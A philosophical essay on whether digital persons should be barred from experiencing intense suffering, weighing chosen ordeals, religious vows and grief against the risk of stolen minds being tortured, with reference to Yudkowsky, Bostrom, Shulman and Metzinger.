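In Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children. The Super Happy People, who are far more advanced than humans, don't feel pain and can't bear to leave others in it. They offer to remove human pain and embarrassment. They also want the three species to adopt some of one another's values. Humans would eat babies that had never become conscious, and the Super Happy People would take up art and humour.

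Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the change. In the other, the crew blow up a star to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity, killing about 15 billion people. Many readers would refuse the change but would not think that refusing it could justify so many deaths.

Someone could admire the lives of the Super Happy People and still object to their deciding what humans should become. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* points out that they have friends, create things and explore space, and argues that this undermines the story's message. But the objection doesn't depend on life without pain being empty. One reader, commenting on the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, wrote that self-identity is vastly more important to people than overall utility. That may be too strong, since many people would accept a changed personality to escape constant agony, but they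 would want to decide for themselves.

Another reader proposed a compromise in which humans would have pain turned off by default and could each choose to turn it on. This takes account of the aliens' concern for children, who feel pain before they are old enough to judge its worth. A similar rule would suit uploads well. The climber and the pilgrim could turn on intense suffering for an agreed period, and nobody would feel it by accident.

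A ban would also be less intrusive if it left people's minds as they were. The computer that runs an upload could pause her ordeal when her distress exceeded the legal limit. She would still be capable of grief and terror, whereas the aliens' proposal would remove that capacity. Pausing would not work well for the mourner, though, because she would still be in agony when she resumed, so someone would have to change what she felt to obey the law.

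### Purposes that nobody needs

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where machines do everything useful better than people can. Nobody would need to work, and a machine might look after a child better than the child's parent did. Digital persons are likely to live in something like this world, if anyone does. Their lives would lack much of what makes human effort necessary, with or without a ban on suffering.

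Bostrom thinks people could adopt artificial purposes. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole, and could carry it there by hand, but she accepts rules that make the task difficult and then tries hard to succeed. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". By this standard, much of mountaineering is already a game, since some summits can be reached by road or cable car. Paris didn't need to run through a forest in Tennessee either, so the value of her finish didn't come from need.

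A purpose someone gives herself can seem weak, because she can drop it as soon as it becomes unpleasant. Bostrom considers several ways to make such purposes harder to abandon. People could use technology to make themselves care about a goal, or take on purposes from other people or from a tradition. For example, if a dying grandmother asks her granddaughter to sing at her funeral, a machine with a better voice can't do it in her place.

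In a solved world, a person who wants to do something that nobody else can do for her has plenty of painless choices, such as enjoying a view, understanding a proof or keeping a promise. So suffering doesn't become more valuable there, as someone might argue, because a machine can climb a mountain for her but can't endure anything for her. Artificial purposes can't replace real need, but adding pain to them doesn't help. A firefighter who enters a simulated building knows that no child will burn if she fails, and pain would not make the rescue any more real.

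### Losses that remain with a perfect substitute

Even if every practice had a painless version that its participants found just as satisfying, a ban would still take away their option of suffering. Sen's distinction between fasting and starving implies that avoiding agony because the law leaves no alternative differs from declining it. An abolitionist can reply that people lose options all the time, including the option to sell themselves into slavery, and are often better off without them.

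The abolitionist can add that this option is dangerous to keep. Bostrom and Shulman expect that criminals could steal, imprison and mistreat digital minds inside a computer without anyone noticing. If a stolen mind had the capacity for agony, the thief could torture it. This reply is stronger than the comparison with slavery, but the same technology could let the thief rewrite the mind, and he might restore a capacity for agony that the person had removed. Removing the capacity would protect people only from criminals who couldn't restore it.

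Digital persons would also lose some continuity with their ancestors. An upload who can suffer as her great-grandparents did may understand their prayers, songs and fears better than a descendant who can't. Yudkowsky hoped that people in his milder world could still read our stories. An abolitionist would point out that we have already lost a good deal of this continuity and are glad of it. In many earlier societies, most parents could expect to bury a child. Parents today understand those families less well than the families' own neighbours did, but nobody proposes bringing back smallpox for that reason. This reply is convincing about imposed suffering, but it applies less to an upload who wants to share one experience with her ancestors and asks nobody else to join her.

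First-hand knowledge of suffering could also matter to other minds. A society that had never felt agony might fail to recognise it in an animal, or in a new kind of digital mind it had created by mistake. The abolitionist can answer that a doctor doesn't need to have had kidney stones to treat them. Metzinger hopes for a theory of suffering that applies to any hardware, and such a theory would be more reliable than sympathy for detecting pain in a mind very unlike our own. But scientists would probably have to test it against the reports of people who had suffered, at least at first. Uploads who remembered agony from their human lives could help, usually without feeling it again, but after they were gone, no inspector enforcing the ban would have felt what it prohibited.

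Religious communities would lose the freedom to decide what their own practices require, and the abolitionist has a weaker answer to this loss than to the other three. He can reply that traditions adapt, since Murugan's worshippers already let women carry milk and the rabbis found no duty to seek out pain on Yom Kippur. He can also point out that governments restrict religious practices that injure children or people who have not agreed to them. These replies show that a religion could survive the ban, but not that a government should decide which vows an adult may keep when he harms nobody else. Bostrom and Shulman want religious values to have some influence on the future, though they also want to put great weight on reducing severe suffering. A total ban would give a pilgrim's values no weight where they matter most to him.

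### Two permanent mistakes

A permanent ban or a permanent permission could be a mistake, and advanced technology could make either unusually hard to undo. Bostrom and Shulman expect that governments could use exact copies of minds committed to a law to enforce it, and that these copies would not retire or lose interest.

| | Banning all intense suffering when some of it was valuable | Permitting it when this leads to extreme suffering |
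|---|---|---|
| Who loses | People who would have chosen an ordeal, and their communities | Volunteers who misjudged it, and victims whose consent someone engineered or faked |
| What a typical victim's life is like | Good, but missing something | Possibly worse than not existing |
| How the harm could grow | Future people might have chosen the same ordeals | One captor could run many copies at high speed |
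| Why nobody might correct it | People may stop wanting what they have lost | Victims may be unable to tell anyone |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million digital persons want an ordeal of intense suffering. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the ordeal has special value, in which case it would be worth 50 units to each of them. The expected loss from a ban is then 1,000 × 50 × 0.2 = 10,000 units. Now suppose that a thief steals one mind and tortures it for a day at 1,000 times normal speed. The victim experiences 1,000 days of torture, which at 100 units a day is a loss of 100,000 units. On these numbers, allowing the ordeals would do more harm than good if it led to more than one extra victim for every ten million people.

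A thief who tortures people will ignore the law in either case, so a permission would produce extra victims only if it made such crimes easier to commit or conceal. Under an absolute ban, an inspector who finds a mind in agony knows at once that something is wrong. If the law has an exception for volunteers, the captor can claim that his victim agreed, and may have edited her to say the same. Companies might exploit the exception too. Metzinger expects unavoidable suffering to become commercially attractive if it makes AI systems learn faster.

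An absolute ban might also hide some suffering. The forum post acknowledges that if creating digital sentience were illegal, people who suspected they had created it might keep quiet. By the same reasoning, a digital widow in terrible grief might avoid her doctor for fear that someone would alter her.

Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering doesn't need this calculation, because preventing even one more victim matters more to her than allowing any number of climbs. For everyone else, the case for banning chosen ordeals depends more on whether inspectors can tell volunteers from victims than on whether suffering has value. Inspectors' ability to do this depends partly on engineering and may change.

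### Rules that expire

A temporary rule has an obvious advantage if the answer may change. Metzinger's proposed moratorium would last until 2050, but governments could repeal it earlier or extend it as they learned more. The forum post similarly argues for a temporary ban on artificial sentience because lifting a ban later would be much easier than getting rid of an industry that depended on such minds. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially those that might remove the will to reverse them.

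That last danger applies to temporary bans too. Suppose a ban on intense suffering is due to expire after 50 years. By then, most digital persons may have grown up without feeling anything worse than mild sorrow. They may vote to renew the ban because the thought of intense suffering horrifies them, much as our suffering would horrify Pearce's aliens. Yudkowsky wonders whether people raised in a less painful world would eliminate heartbreak as well, and says he doesn't know whether they would be wrong.

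Lawmakers could guard against this by making the ban lapse unless each new generation renewed it, and by keeping the knowledge needed to restore the capacity for suffering. They could also let a small number of uploads try chosen ordeals, limited to one copy and a fixed length of experienced time, with a way to stop that nobody else could disable. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a person examine a change to her mind and approve or veto it. A version of the climber saved before the ordeal could likewise examine its effects and say whether she would still choose it. Her verdict would be better evidence than the climber's own praise, since she would have no suffering of her own to justify, though she would know the ordeal only from outside.

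A delay would harm some people more than others. The climber doesn't age and has a backup, so she can attempt her miserable ascent in 50 years. The pilgrim may be able to postpone his vow, if his tradition allows it. The mourner can't wait, because her husband has just died. She could have herself paused until the ban ended, but she would miss his funeral and 50 years of her children's lives. If a temporary ban allowed only one exception, it should probably be for mourners.
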